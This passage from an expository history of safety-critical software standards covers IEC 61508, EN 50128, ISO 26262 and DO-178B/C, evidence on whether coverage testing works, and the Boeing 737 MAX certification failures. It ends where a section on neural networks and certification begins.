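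| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

If workers lift the cover every day, the right-hand column applies. At SIL 2, the guard must average less than one dangerous failure per million hours of continuous operation, or about 114 years.

After n hours of testing without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 3/n per hour. Showing that the rate is below the upper limit for SIL 1, 10⁻⁵ per hour, therefore takes 300,000 failure-free hours, which 34 copies can complete in about a year. For SIL 4, the upper limit is 10⁻⁸ per hour and the test would take 300 million hours, so a SIL 4 claim has to rely on evidence other than failure-free testing.

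For hardware, engineers calculate the failure rate from data on the parts. According to Brazendale, however, the draft did not accept a purely theoretical prediction at SIL 3 and 4, and required the components to have a record of use in many similar systems, with relevant failure data. The published standard also sets the lowest failure rate anyone may claim for a single system, at 10⁻⁵ per demand or 10⁻⁹ per hour.

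For software, the standard provides tables that grade techniques by SIL, and a developer who prefers a technique not listed has to justify it in detail. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010) states that the probability of systematic failures, which come from mistakes in design or use, "cannot in general be quantified", but it still lets a developer claim to have achieved the numerical target by meeting all the standard's requirements.

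IEC 61508 goes further than DO-178B, which contains no error rates for software. It lets an engineer treat software as if its failure rate had been measured. This is useful in a plant, where the safety calculation needs a figure for every element. But the figure rests on a list of techniques, and the IEC says it based its requirements for systematic faults on practical experience in industry. That basis is fully open to Littlewood and Strigini's objection that past success with a process adds only limited confidence in the next product.

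The standard also does not determine how safe a plant must be. Brazendale explains that the experts who drafted the method left this out because it is a legal question. Each country's law still sets the level of safety.

### The railway version

CENELEC was circulating a draft of its railway software standard, EN 50128, by 1997. It published the first edition in 2001 and a second in 2011. The standard covers software for railway control and protection, such as a signalling system that keeps two trains off the same stretch of track. Companion standards cover the safety of the whole railway system (EN 50126), electronic signalling equipment (EN 50129) and, from 2017, software on board trains (EN 50657).

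EN 50128 takes its integrity levels and graded tables from the work on IEC 61508 and adds a SIL 0 for software below the lowest safety level. In CENELEC's *EN 50128:2001*, the annex with the tables is normative, meaning it is part of the standard rather than advice. National committees in more than 30 countries belong to CENELEC and must adopt its standards unaltered as their own, whereas the IEC issues its standards as recommendations.

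The grades work in the same way in EN 50128 and in its successor, EN 50716, published as CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2023):

- **M**: the technique is mandatory.
- **HR**: highly recommended. A developer who leaves it out must record why and what replaces it.
- **R**: recommended, as part of a package.
- **–**: no recommendation for or against.
- **NR**: positively not recommended. A developer who uses it must record the reasons.

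The tables also list approved combinations of techniques. For software architecture at SIL 3 and 4, one is defensive programming (code that checks its own inputs and results), diverse programming (separately written versions), fully defined interfaces and a structured design method, plus one technique from a short list. If the developer uses an approved combination, the assessor must accept the choice and may only check that the team has applied it correctly. The developer must persuade the assessor to accept any other combination.

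DO-178B mostly states what a developer must show and leaves the method open, whereas the railway tables list methods but let a developer argue for another. This is easier for companies with conventional software, which can choose from the list and know that their choice will be accepted, than for companies with a new technique, which must argue successfully for it.

#### The assessor and the safety case

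In European railways, the developer assembles a safety case, a written argument with evidence that the system is safe enough for a stated use. According to Delseny and colleagues, a person outside the development team must carry out an independent safety assessment of the system and its safety case before anyone can apply for safety approval. The assessor writes a report on how the design meets its requirements and can attach conditions to the system's operation. The approving authority relies on the assessor's opinion, and if the evidence doesn't convince the assessor, the applicant may have to supply more.

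European law adds a procedure for judging risk, the Common Safety Method in Regulation 402/2013. It applies when a company changes the railway's equipment, operation or organisation, for example by installing a new controller for the barriers at a level crossing. If the change is significant, the company must carry out a full risk assessment. The method allows three grounds for accepting a risk.

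The first ground is a code of practice. The railway shows that the controller follows recognised rules for this kind of equipment, and it need not analyse the familiar hazards again. Delseny and colleagues identify the main railway standards, including EN 50128, as codes of practice. The second ground is comparison with a reference system. The railway compares the controller with one already working at similar crossings and shows that the differences neither add risks nor increase existing ones. French railways already used this principle under the name GAME, short for "globally at least equivalent". The third ground is explicit risk analysis. The railway estimates, in numbers or in words, how often the barriers might stay up as a train approaches, and shows that the risk is low enough.

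When a technique has no code of practice and no comparable system is in service, the only option left is explicit analysis, which for complex software again requires probabilities that nobody can measure.

Detailed European specifications for trains and infrastructure set out how equipment must perform and how to evaluate it. Delseny and colleagues describe a procedure for "innovative solutions" that lets a single manufacturer propose a product that departs from these specifications. The manufacturer lists the departures and submits the list to the European Commission, which may consult the EU Agency for Railways and others. If the Commission approves, experts write new specifications and an evaluation method, which later become part of the rules. If it refuses, the manufacturer can't use the solution.

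### What the tables say about artificial intelligence

IEC 61508 and EN 50128 both mention artificial intelligence (AI) in their software architecture tables. Milburn and Erskine (2019), writing about autonomous railways, and *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by the chip maker Analog Devices, give the same reading of the IEC grades. EN 50128 is stricter than IEC 61508 at SIL 1.

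| Standard | Below SIL 1 | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Outside the standard | No recommendation | Not recommended | Not recommended | Not recommended |
| EN 50128 | No recommendation | Not recommended | Not recommended | Not recommended | Not recommended |

EN 50128 makes no recommendation for or against AI at SIL 0, which CENELEC's *SIST EN 50128:2011/A2:2020* (2020) renamed "Basic Integrity". From SIL 1 upwards it recommends against AI, but a developer may still use it after recording the reasons and convincing the assessor. Delseny and colleagues correctly write that the standard does not recommend AI above SIL 0, but their conclusion that it recognises AI as effective for certain tasks "exclusively" at SIL 0 is too strong. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act on the Sustainability* (2022) goes further and describes AI as previously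 "forbidden" in industries under IEC 61508, which the grades don't support either.

In practice, "not recommended" may have differed little from a ban. A supplier who chose AI for a SIL 4 signalling function would have had to justify going against the standard's explicit advice, while a rival with conventional software could use an approved combination of techniques. Delseny and colleagues reported in 2021 that the automatic systems performing safety-critical railway tasks, such as signalling and speed control, did not use machine learning. That could be because "not recommended" worked as a ban, or because machine learning was not yet good enough for the job.

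The tables are also weak evidence of what experts thought about machine learning. In EN 50128 the entry's full name is "Artificial Intelligence – Fault Correction", and the standard associates it with predicting faults from trends, correcting them, and supporting maintenance and monitoring. That sounds like the rule-based expert systems of the 1980s and early 1990s, in which programmers wrote down a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules. The drafters probably weren't thinking of neural networks that recognise a person on the track, which are a different kind of program with a different purpose. Only the 2023 successor put "Machine Learning" in the entry's name, and it kept the old grades.

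### From MISRA to ISO 26262

The car industry's early guidance came from the Motor Industry Software Reliability Association (MISRA), a British group of carmakers, suppliers and researchers. MISRA began as a project in SafeIT, a UK government programme, and published its *Development Guidelines for Vehicle Based Software* in November 1994. After the public funding ended, the members kept working together and in 1998 published MISRA C, a widely used set of rules for writing safer programs in C.

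The 1994 guidelines graded failures by how well the driver could still control the car, from "nuisance only" to "uncontrollable", and assigned each grade an integrity level from 0 to 4. Controllability suits cars because the harm from a failure depends heavily on speed and traffic, which the designer can't know in advance. But a company can test whether ordinary drivers can keep a car in its lane when the power steering cuts out.

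IEC 61508 didn't fit cars well. It was developed around industrial plants, where, as Brazendale notes, good practice keeps the protection system separate from the controls. In a car, the brakes and steering are both controls and safety equipment. German and French companies began drafting a version of the standard for cars in the early 2000s, and an ISO working group took over in 2005. ISO published the result, ISO 26262, in 2011 for passenger cars and extended it in 2018 to lorries, buses and motorcycles. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) describes it as one of the most influential of nearly 900 ISO standards for the car industry.

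ISO 26262 replaces the SIL with the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL). Engineers imagine a malfunction in a particular driving situation and rate it on three scales.

| Rating | Severity (S) | Exposure (E): how common the situation is | Controllability (C): drivers able to avoid harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Light or moderate injuries | Very rare | 99% or more |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Under 1% of driving time | 90% or more |
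| 3 | Life-threatening or fatal injuries | 1 to 10% of driving time | Under 90% |
| 4 | – | Over 10% of driving time | – |

The standard has a table covering every combination of the three ratings, but adding the ratings gives the same answer. A total of 10 means ASIL D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. A lower total requires only the company's ordinary quality management.

Suppose that a steering motor turns the wheels by itself at motorway speed. People may die (S3), cars spend much of their time on fast roads (E4), and few drivers could react in time (C3). The total is 10, so the software that controls the motor needs ASIL D. If the designers choose a motor weak enough for 95% of drivers to hold the wheel against it, controllability improves to C2 and the level drops to ASIL C. The same malfunction during parking might rate S1, E3 and C2, a total of 6, and need no ASIL. The same motor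 is used in every situation, so its software must meet the highest level that any of them requires.

The classification depends heavily on the carmaker's own judgement, such as whether 89% or 91% of drivers would cope. Higher levels cost more to meet, so the carmaker has a reason to prefer a lower one. Aircraft makers have the same incentive, but the FAA gives them worked examples and reviews their classifications.

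Apart from the ASIL, the content of ISO 26262 resembles that of the other standards. Delseny and colleagues point to several levels of requirements with traceability between them, tests at each level, and strict version control. ISO 26262 is distinctive in separating safety requirements from ordinary functional ones, which obliges engineers to analyse whether the two are independent. Its tables also grade techniques, and at ASIL D they list modified condition/decision coverage, which DO-178B requires at level A, as "highly recommended". The tables have no grade for "not recommended" and no entry for AI.

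ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, so it does not cover a camera that works as designed but misclassifies a white lorry as sky. ISO later addressed such cases in ISO 21448, and machine learning specifically in ISO/PAS 8800.

### What gives each standard its force

Publishing a standard doesn't make anyone follow it, and Fisher and colleagues observe that many existing standards are never used by any regulator. DO-178C, EN 50128 and ISO 26262 are all formally voluntary, but the pressure to follow them comes from different sources.

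| | Aviation: DO-178C | European rail: EN 50128 | Cars: ISO 26262 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main source of force | The regulator accepts it as a means of compliance | Railway law and independent assessment | Contracts and liability, with some support from type approval in Europe |
| Who examines the safety evidence before use | The regulator | An independent assessor, then the authority | Mainly the companies themselves |
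| What a company must do to depart from it | Show the regulator that the alternative is equivalent | Justify the departure to the assessor | Satisfy the customer and, after an accident, perhaps a court |

A carmaker that buys a brake controller can write the ASIL into the contract, and a supplier who ignores ISO 26262 then loses the sale. The standard asks both companies to agree in writing on how they divide the safety work. Delseny and colleagues write that no certification exists for car equipment as such, and that companies adopt standards voluntarily, at least for the commercial advantage. ISO 26262 calls for an independent assessment at the higher levels, but even at ASIL D, the highest, the assessor may work in another department of the same company if the project's managers have no authority over that department.

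In a liability case, the injured person's lawyers can ask why the maker did less than its own industry considers good practice. Following the standard doesn't guarantee that the maker will win, but a maker that ignored it would struggle to explain why.

Public authorities play a smaller part. Under United Nations rules used in European type approval, makers must document how complex electronic braking and steering systems stay safe when something fails, and an approved technical service examines the documents. The rules do not require makers to use ISO 26262. In the United States, where makers certify their own vehicles, outsiders may not see the safety evidence until there is a defect investigation or a lawsuit.

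In general industry, English law requires companies to reduce risk to "as low as reasonably practicable", and Ladkin (2008) reports that HSE uses IEC 61508 to judge whether they have done so. IEC (2022) likewise says that safety regulators use international standards to decide what is reasonable. A broad legal duty can thus make a voluntary standard almost a requirement, even if no law names it. The IEC leaves certification to independent bodies.

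#### Who started the work, and who paid

The origins of these standards differ more than their contents. HSE, a publicly funded regulator, produced the guidelines that led towards IEC 61508 and employed people who worked on the standard. MISRA, an industry group, began with government funding and continued without it. Carmakers and their suppliers started ISO 26262 because they wanted a common set of requirements across a long supply chain. EN 50128 came from CENELEC's national committees at a time when the state still owned most of Europe's railways. The experts on those committees worked mostly for signalling manufacturers and railway companies. Employers generally paid for their experts' work on all the formal committees, as they did at RTCA.

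Regulators and taxpayers thus contributed more to the early work than one might expect from the term "industry standard". Governments got involved when the technique was new and companies had little reason to pay for guidance that their competitors could use for free. Companies took over once they had products to sell and wanted the same rules for everyone. Of these standards, ISO 26262 came most fully from within its own industry, and its users also face the least outside checking before their products reach the public.

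## 1993 to 2020: whether the standards make software safe

Nobody can measure how often critical software will fail, so an industry can follow a standard for decades without learning whether it works. Most of the evidence comes from aviation, where investigators examine accidents thoroughly and publish their findings.

### The accident record

By 2014 more than 22,000 certified jets were in service, and Daniels (2014), in *The Efficacy of DO-178B*, knew of no passenger flight in which an aircraft had been destroyed by what investigators called a software failure. He found this "comforting and surprising". Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, reports the same record and adds that software has prevented many crashes. Accidents in which disoriented crews flew sound aircraft into mountains once caused half of all aviation deaths, and systems that warn pilots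 of approaching ground have largely ended them.

The record is better than the regulations require. Rushby explains the limit of one in a billion by imagining a type with 100 aircraft, which together fly about 10 million hours before they retire. If the designers allow about one catastrophic failure in all that time, the total probability is 10⁻⁷ per hour. Dividing this equally among 100 possible catastrophic failures in each aircraft gives 10⁻⁹ per hour for each. Daniels's 22,000 jets would together fly 66 million hours a year, at 3,000 hours each. The limit would then allow six or seven catastrophic failures a year from all systems, and investigators had attributed none to software.

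But the count depends on what qualifies as a software failure. In 1993 an Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw on a wet runway, and its wheels skidded instead of turning. The software therefore treated the aircraft as not yet landed and delayed the systems that slow it down. The A320 ran off the end of the runway and burned, and two people died. The count excludes this crash because the code did what its requirements specified. Daniels writes that in most of the computer-related incidents in a compendium by Peter Ladkin, the software likewise met a requirement that turned out to be unsafe.

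The US National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) cites a study of fatal accidents in which coding errors accounted for only 3% of the failures that software developers caused. Mistakes in requirements are the largest class, followed by poor design of what the operator sees and does. DO-178B deals mainly with whether the code meets its requirements, so the record suggests that the standard works well for its intended purpose. The standard deals much less with whether the requirements are safe.

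Certified code does contain errors. In August 2005 the displays on a Boeing 777 out of Perth indicated that it was both flying too fast and about to stall. The navigation unit had logged an earlier accelerometer failure, but a software flaw kept it from checking that log after a restart. The aircraft climbed 2,000 feet before the captain regained control and flew back to Perth. Daniels worries about cases like this because the pilots, not the software process, prevented the accident.

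### What coverage testing finds

Another approach is to examine a single requirement of the standard. MC/DC, the test-coverage measure for level A software, is a good candidate because it is expensive and companies have complained about it for years. Dupuy and Leveson (2000) noted in *An Empirical Evaluation of the MCDC Coverage Criterion on the HETE-2 Satellite* that neither side had published much data, so they tried MC/DC on the software that kept a real satellite pointing in the right direction. HETE-2 was a small scientific satellite built at MIT for NASA, and this software was about 6,000 lines long. Dupuy and Leveson tested the code against its requirements, measured which parts those tests had missed, and then wrote extra tests to reach MC/DC.

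Most of the extra tests showed that the code was correct, but some exposed errors that the first round had missed. In one case, an early version of the program recorded the state of the satellite's four solar panels as a single number, 1 for open and 0 for folded. The programmers later gave each panel its own digit, but parts of the code still checked for the old 1. With all the panels open, the program therefore calculated as if they were folded. The effect on the satellite's motion was too small to notice in the simulations, but the tests revealed the error because a branch of the code never ran. In another case, the code written to handle faults in a magnetic sensor crashed the program when such a fault was simulated.

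The extra work took about 40% of the testing time. The study gives good evidence for measuring coverage but weaker evidence for MC/DC in particular. Dupuy and Leveson found one problem that the less strict measures could have missed, and it would have done no damage. Only 11% of the program's decisions contained more than one condition, and for the rest MC/DC is the same as decision coverage. They also stress that the study is a single data point, since it covers only one satellite.

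Practitioners were less impressed. In a 1999 survey of the aviation software industry, quoted by the National Research Council, 59% said that MC/DC testing rarely revealed errors and 12% said that it never did. About 75% called its cost substantial or nearly prohibitive. Having to pay for the testing may have influenced their opinions, but there may be a better explanation for the difference. Rushby points out that tests drawn from the requirements can achieve MC/DC only if the requirements are almost as detailed as the code. Teams that expect to be measured this way may therefore write better requirements and remove errors long before they run the coverage tool. A count of errors found by testing would not include that benefit.

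The most damaging result comes from Andy German and Gavin Mooney, who ran static analysis, an automatic examination of program text, on certified software from a military transport aircraft. They found no significant difference in anomaly rates between level A and level B software. They judged only about 1% of the anomalies relevant to safety, but the National Research Council describes many of those as serious. The council concludes that MC/DC, as practised on that software, did little to find the serious defects that remained.

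That inference goes a little too far. Static analysis is good at finding errors such as a variable used before it has a value, whereas MC/DC is meant to catch faulty logic. The programs at the two levels were also different, and a level A program may be harder to write. But level A also demands more independent checks than level B, and nothing in the study suggests that any of the extra work helped. The choice of programming language made a far larger difference. German found about one anomaly per 250 lines in SPARK, a restricted language designed for analysis, and consistently high rates in C.

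Companies can also meet MC/DC with weaker tests by restructuring their code. In *The Effect of Program and Model Structure on the Effectiveness of MC/DC*, Gay, Rajan and colleagues (2014) found that when programmers split complicated decisions into simple ones, MC/DC requires fewer tests and finds fewer faults. For example, a cockpit warning that sounds if "(A and B) or C" is true (low with the gear up, or test button pressed) needs four tests. If a programmer stores the result of "A and B" as X and then evaluates "X or C", three tests satisfy MC/DC for both steps: 110, 010 and 101 (the values of A, B and C). A program that ignored the landing gear altogether would pass all three, because the only test with the gear down also has the button pressed, which sounds the warning anyway. Gay and colleagues write that developers have an economic incentive to "cheat" in this way, and recommend measuring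 coverage on the more complex version.

### Why a good record proves so little

McDermid (2001) asked in *Software Safety* whether there was any evidence that the risk from software falls as the assurance level rises. *Software Safety: Why is there no Consensus?*, which he wrote with David Pumfrey the same year, addressed the disagreement among published standards. McDermid (2014) briefly explained this disagreement in *Nothing is Certain but Doubt and Tests*, saying that standards come out of a social process, do not reflect what any one company does, and leave a great deal to interpretation.

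The standards differ in what they ask of the most critical software. Aviation requires MC/DC, the car industry highly recommends it, and the railways let developers choose from approved combinations of techniques. If anyone had known which techniques reduced accidents, the committees would have had a strong reason to converge. Consensus within each industry was therefore agreement about what competent people did, and it doesn't show that they had measured the results.

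In *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, Graydon and Holloway of NASA argue that relying on a standard without knowing whether it works is an experiment, and an unplanned one because nobody collects the right data. Compliance could correlate with safety because careful companies both follow standards and write good software. Some people at a 2014 workshop that Graydon and Holloway organised on how to test the standards thought that the best teams would go on producing safe software if the standards disappeared.

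An unusually large number of things besides DO-178 could explain aviation's safety record. Rushby lists the small number of experienced suppliers, the close involvement of Airbus and Boeing in their suppliers' work, the habit of learning from every incident, and gradual change from one generation of aircraft to the next. Duplicate computers and sensors keep many faults from reaching the controls. Pilots can switch off automation that malfunctions, and regulators can refuse a certificate. Aviation had all of these safeguards alongside DO-178, and another industry does not acquire them by copying the document.

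Certification had visibly poor results in computer security. Like the software safety standards, the Common Criteria, an international security scheme, grades assurance by level and relies heavily on documentation. The National Research Council reports that Microsoft spent many millions of dollars getting Windows 2000 evaluated. Its successor, Windows Server 2003, had about half the rate of critical vulnerabilities before anyone had evaluated it, because Microsoft had looked for likely attacks and run analysis tools during development. Evaluated products in general did no better than others, so documentation and assurance levels are evidently not enough to produce good software.

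The council nevertheless thinks DO-178B may work through its effect on people, because a demanding standard drives out less skilled engineers and forces managers to spend money on safety. One engineer told the council that once his managers had to pay, they became more open to better practices in general. If this is how the standard works, its details matter less than whether somebody enforces it.

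Graydon and Holloway show that saying a standard "works" can mean at least four things. A standard might limit the uncertainty about how software will behave, prevent particular known mistakes, make developers more competent, or give certifiers the leverage to demand a safer design. The last depends almost entirely on the certifier. A car company that assesses its own software against ISO 26262 would get little of that benefit, even if that standard's text were as good as DO-178's.

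Daniels proposed an experiment in which one team would verify an existing open-source program to level D, while a second team worked up through levels C, B and A and counted the defects found for the effort spent. McDermid proposed asking experts whether each higher level in a standard removes more uncertainty than the one below, and suspected that EN 50128 would fail this test because of how its requirements are worded. Companies hold historical data that would do more to settle whether the standards make software safe, but they have commercial and legal reasons to keep it private.

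Companies regularly propose dropping DO-178B objectives to save money. Daniels warned that if nobody knows why the standard works, the industry could drop the part that matters and discover the mistake through an accident.

### DO-178C and its supplements

The committees revising DO-178B faced that danger and left most of the text alone. Work began in 2005, the joint committee finished in November 2011, and RTCA put the new version, DO-178C, on sale in January 2012. The FAA recognised it in 2013. The number of objectives for Level A rose from 66 to 71, and the number of those needing independence rose from 25 to 30. One addition dealt with files, such as configuration tables, that change what a program does without changing its code. Developers must either verify such a file together with the program or test the program across every value the file may hold.

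Guidance on new techniques went into separate documents. DO-331 covers software that engineers develop from graphical or mathematical models, DO-332 covers object-oriented programming, and DO-333 covers formal methods. Each supplement adds, removes or changes objectives for projects that use the technique, with the same authority as the main text. A fourth document, DO-330, explains how to qualify software tools, and other industries can use it too. Specialists could therefore write the rules for their own technique without reopening the whole standard, although all the documents were published together.

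The group that wrote DO-332 argued for years over object-oriented programming, but aviation adopted the technique only in part, even after the standard permitted it. Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) observe in *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* that some typical object-oriented features never reached safety-critical systems, because the benefit did not justify the extra cost of checking them.

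Formal methods did better. They prove mathematically that a program has a property for every input it could receive, whereas a test shows it for only one. For example, a tool can work out the range of values each variable could hold. If a divisor always lies between 1 and 20, the program can never divide by zero at that point, and no test is needed to show it. A sound tool may raise a false alarm about correct code, but it never passes code that could fail in the way it checks for.

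Urban and Miné (2021), in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*, describe how aviation companies combine several of them:

- Frama-C proves that individual functions do what their specifications require, which can replace part of the unit testing. Automatic solvers complete 95% of the proofs, and engineers help with the rest.
- Astrée checks whole programs of up to a few million lines for run-time errors such as arithmetic overflow.
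- Other analysers calculate the longest time a program can take and the most memory it can use, or how much accuracy it loses through rounding.
- CompCert translates the source code into machine code, with a mathematical proof that the translation adds no errors.

The tools depend on one another. CompCert's guarantee holds only if the source code is free of certain errors, and Astrée establishes that it is. CompCert then ensures that what engineers have proved about the source code also holds for the compiled program on the aircraft.

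The history of formal methods is encouraging for people who want rules to grow out of a technical field. Academic researchers developed the underlying ideas from the late 1960s, and toolmakers then turned them into products that worked on industrial code. The standard gave credit for formal methods in 2011, after these tools existed. But the proofs still start from a specification, and if that specification is unsafe, a program proved to meet it can be unsafe too.

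### The argument that the standard leaves out

A safety case includes an argument for why its evidence should be convincing. DO-178C contains a long list of evidence but no such argument. Rushby suggests that committee members must have argued about why each item was needed, and so built a kind of general safety case that nobody wrote down. The committee did publish brief reasons for its objectives in a companion document, DO-248C, but Graydon and Holloway say these fall short of an overall argument.

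The omission matters when a company wants to use a different method, because the company must show that the method serves the intent of the objective it replaces. The purpose of MC/DC could be to make testing thorough, to force detailed requirements, or to reveal code that can never run. A substitute that only made testing thorough would look equivalent but lose the other two benefits.

Holloway (2013) set out to reconstruct the missing argument as an explicit assurance case, using a notation that draws claims as boxes, with the reasoning and evidence for each claim below it. In outline, the argument is that the software is acceptably safe on this aircraft because the system engineers have given it a safe and complete set of requirements, the developers have refined those requirements correctly, the finished program satisfies them and does nothing else, and the developers have worked with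 a rigour that matches the harm an error could do.

The argument has two weak points. The first is its opening premise, which DO-178C takes from a separate system safety assessment and does not check. The second is the step from rigour to safety. The FAA limits how often something may fail, but every objective in DO-178C is about whether the program is correct, so the argument needs a reason why more work on correctness should mean fewer failures per hour.

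Rushby points to an answer that Littlewood and others had proposed. If the work gives an engineer good reason to be 99% sure that a program contains no dangerous fault, then the probability that a whole fleet gets through its life without a software accident is at least 99%. This holds whether that life lasts a million hours or a billion, because a program without such a fault never fails dangerously. Higher levels add more checks and so raise the 99%. This argument avoids the impossible amounts of testing and explains what the levels could be for. Someone still has to justify the 99%, and the anomalies that German and Mooney found in level A software are a reason to be cautious about choosing a high number.

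Holloway's reconstruction helped lead to the FAA's later work on more general criteria, called Overarching Properties. The Boeing 737 MAX was the hardest test of the first premise.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing 157. Both aircraft were nearly new 737 MAXs, and in both, software repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

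The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward and higher. When the plane meets the oncoming air at a steep angle, called a high angle of attack, the engine housings produce lift that tends to tip the nose up further. The pilot's control column then feels lighter than the regulations allow. To correct this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), a function in the flight control computer that tilts the horizontal tail to bring the nose down. MCAS operated only in manual flight with the flaps up.

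Boeing first designed MCAS for rare high-speed manoeuvres. It started only when the angle of attack was high and acceleration was strong, and it could move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees. Flight tests in 2016 showed similar handling at low speed, where the tail has to move further to have the same effect. Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and dropped the acceleration condition, so MCAS now depended only on the angle of attack, which it read from one of the aircraft's two sensors. If the pilots corrected the tail with their electric switches, MCAS waited five seconds and, if the reading was still high, moved it again.

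On the Lion Air flight, the sensor in use read about 21 degrees too high, and MCAS activated more than 20 times. The captain kept countering it, but the first officer did so less fully after taking over, and the aircraft dived. The Ethiopian crew, who knew about the first crash, switched off the electric motor that moves the tail. They were flying too fast to turn the tail back by hand, and after they restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

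#### Requirements, hazard assumptions and code

| What went wrong | Where it arose | Does DO-178 cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| One faulty sensor could trigger MCAS | System design and requirements | No |
| MCAS could repeat its command without limit | Requirements | No |
| Boeing rated a false activation as "major" in normal flight | Hazard assessment | No, it takes the rating as given |
| Boeing assumed that pilots would respond correctly within seconds | Hazard assessment | No |
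| Pilots' manuals did not describe MCAS | Disclosure and training | No |
| An alert that the two sensors disagreed was inactive on most aircraft | Display software that did not meet Boeing's requirement | Yes |

Boeing rated the hazard of a false activation as major, two classes below catastrophic, so the FAA's ban on catastrophic single failures did not apply and the system could rely on one sensor. The rating depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would recognise a runaway tail, correct it and switch off the motor. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that Boeing had tested this in a simulator by moving the tail, without simulating the faulty sensor that would cause the movement. In the real flights, the sensor also set off speed and altitude alerts and a stall warning that shook the control column, and the crews had to make sense of everything at once.

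The code for MCAS did what its requirements specified. The only software that clearly failed to match its requirements was the disagreement alert, which the supplier had tied to an optional display that most airlines had not bought. Boeing discovered this in 2017 and planned to correct it in a later update. Indonesia's investigators listed the missing alert among the contributing factors, although the alert played no part in moving the tail. A working alert might have helped mechanics find the bad sensor after the previous day's flight, which had the same trouble.

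#### How the FAA delegated its findings

FAA staff do not examine every document for a new airliner. Congress has long allowed the agency to delegate, and for decades it relied on manufacturers' engineers whom it approved individually. Rushby concedes that this looks like a conflict of interest, but notes that these engineers know their systems better than any outsider could and that there are more of them.

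In 2009 Boeing moved to Organization Designation Authorization, under which the FAA now approved a unit within the company, and Boeing chose and managed the people in it. An FAA office with a few dozen staff oversaw the unit's roughly 1,500 people. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the MAX, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general. In a Boeing survey that year, 39% of the unit's engineers who responded said they had perceived undue pressure.

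The FAA also lacked information. Its flight-test staff knew that MCAS had grown more powerful, but the inspector general found that key certification engineers and the officials deciding on pilot training did not. Boeing had not sent them a revised safety assessment. The company had a commercial reason to keep MCAS inconspicuous. It had promised airlines that pilots of older 737s could move to the MAX without simulator training, and had agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if they needed it.

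#### What the inquiries concluded

Indonesia's final report, in October 2019, listed nine contributing factors, including the single sensor, the assumptions about pilots, maintenance errors and the crew's handling of the emergency. It also found that the assumptions about pilots had been consistent with industry guidelines and that the design had met the certification requirements. In the same month the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, reported that none of the documents sent to the FAA contained an assessment of MCAS as a complete function. The panel also found signs of undue pressure on Boeing's delegated engineers.

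In January 2020 an advisory committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary took a milder view. It considered the delegation system sound but recommended improvements. In September 2020 the majority staff of the House transportation committee blamed the crashes on faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, concealment by its management and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. The House investigators concluded that the rules themselves were at fault, because an aircraft that complied with them had crashed twice in five months.

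#### Two ways to read the accidents

On one reading, the MAX shows what happens when industry certifies itself. Boeing chose the hazard rating for MCAS, though it stood to lose money from a higher one, and its own employees approved much of the supporting work. Writing a rule by consensus gives little protection when a company applies it largely alone. Competitors and regulators helped write DO-178B, but when Boeing applied the rules to MCAS, Airbus was not there to object and often the FAA wasn't either.

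The other reading is that the software standard played no part in the accidents. Boeing's requirements for MCAS were unsafe, and DO-178 assumes that the requirements are safe. More coverage testing would have confirmed that MCAS lowered the nose whenever the sensor reading was high. This reading is correct, though incomplete, and the accidents are not evidence that DO-178 fails at its own task.

But this view understates the consensus system's responsibility. The guidelines for assessing whole aircraft systems also come from an industry committee, at SAE, and the assumptions about how quickly pilots react came from FAA guidance. Neither had been tested against a crew facing several alarms at once. The DO-178 committee chose what its standard would cover, and even a standard that works perfectly within its scope does not protect passengers from errors outside it if nobody is checking for them.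 The first reading better explains why the error survived, though the second better explains where it was made.

Neither reading simply supports imposing rules from outside. The FAA had full authority to require a second sensor, and foreign regulators with no stake in Boeing's sales had also accepted the aircraft. The regulators lacked a clear account of how MCAS worked, and the people who had that knowledge were at Boeing.

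#### The 2020 law

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020, a month after the FAA cleared a redesigned MAX to fly. The new MCAS compares the readings from both sensors, activates only once for each event, and cannot move the tail so far that the pilots can't counter it with the control column. The FAA also required simulator training for pilots.

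The act leaves DO-178C unchanged and keeps delegation, but with tighter controls. The FAA must approve the individual members of a company's unit and assign its own advisers to them, and managers who interfere with the members' work face civil penalties. For critical systems and unusual design features, the agency may not delegate its findings until it has checked the underlying assumptions about human behaviour. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including details of any system that moves the flight controls without a pilot's command. The act also protects whistleblowers at manufacturers and requires an independent panel to review Boeing's safety culture.

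## 2016 to 2021: why neural networks do not fit the standards

After the 737 MAX crashes, investigators could read the requirements for MCAS and see that it relied on one sensor. If a neural network had done the same job, much of its intended behaviour would have been defined only by training examples, with no written requirements for investigators to examine. Between about 2016 and 2021, engineers and researchers worked out how far this lack of written requirements undermines standards such as DO-178C.

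In 2016, an FAA report separated adaptive systems, which keep learning in service, from non-adaptive ones, according to *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023). Most later work deals with frozen networks, which do not learn in service. Vidot and colleagues found large gaps in the standards even for these networks, but they expected the regulations above the standards to stay the same. European rules require equipment to perform its intended function safely in all foreseeable conditions. That requirement can apply to a network just as it does to any other program, but it is difficult to show that a network complies.

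### From requirements to weights

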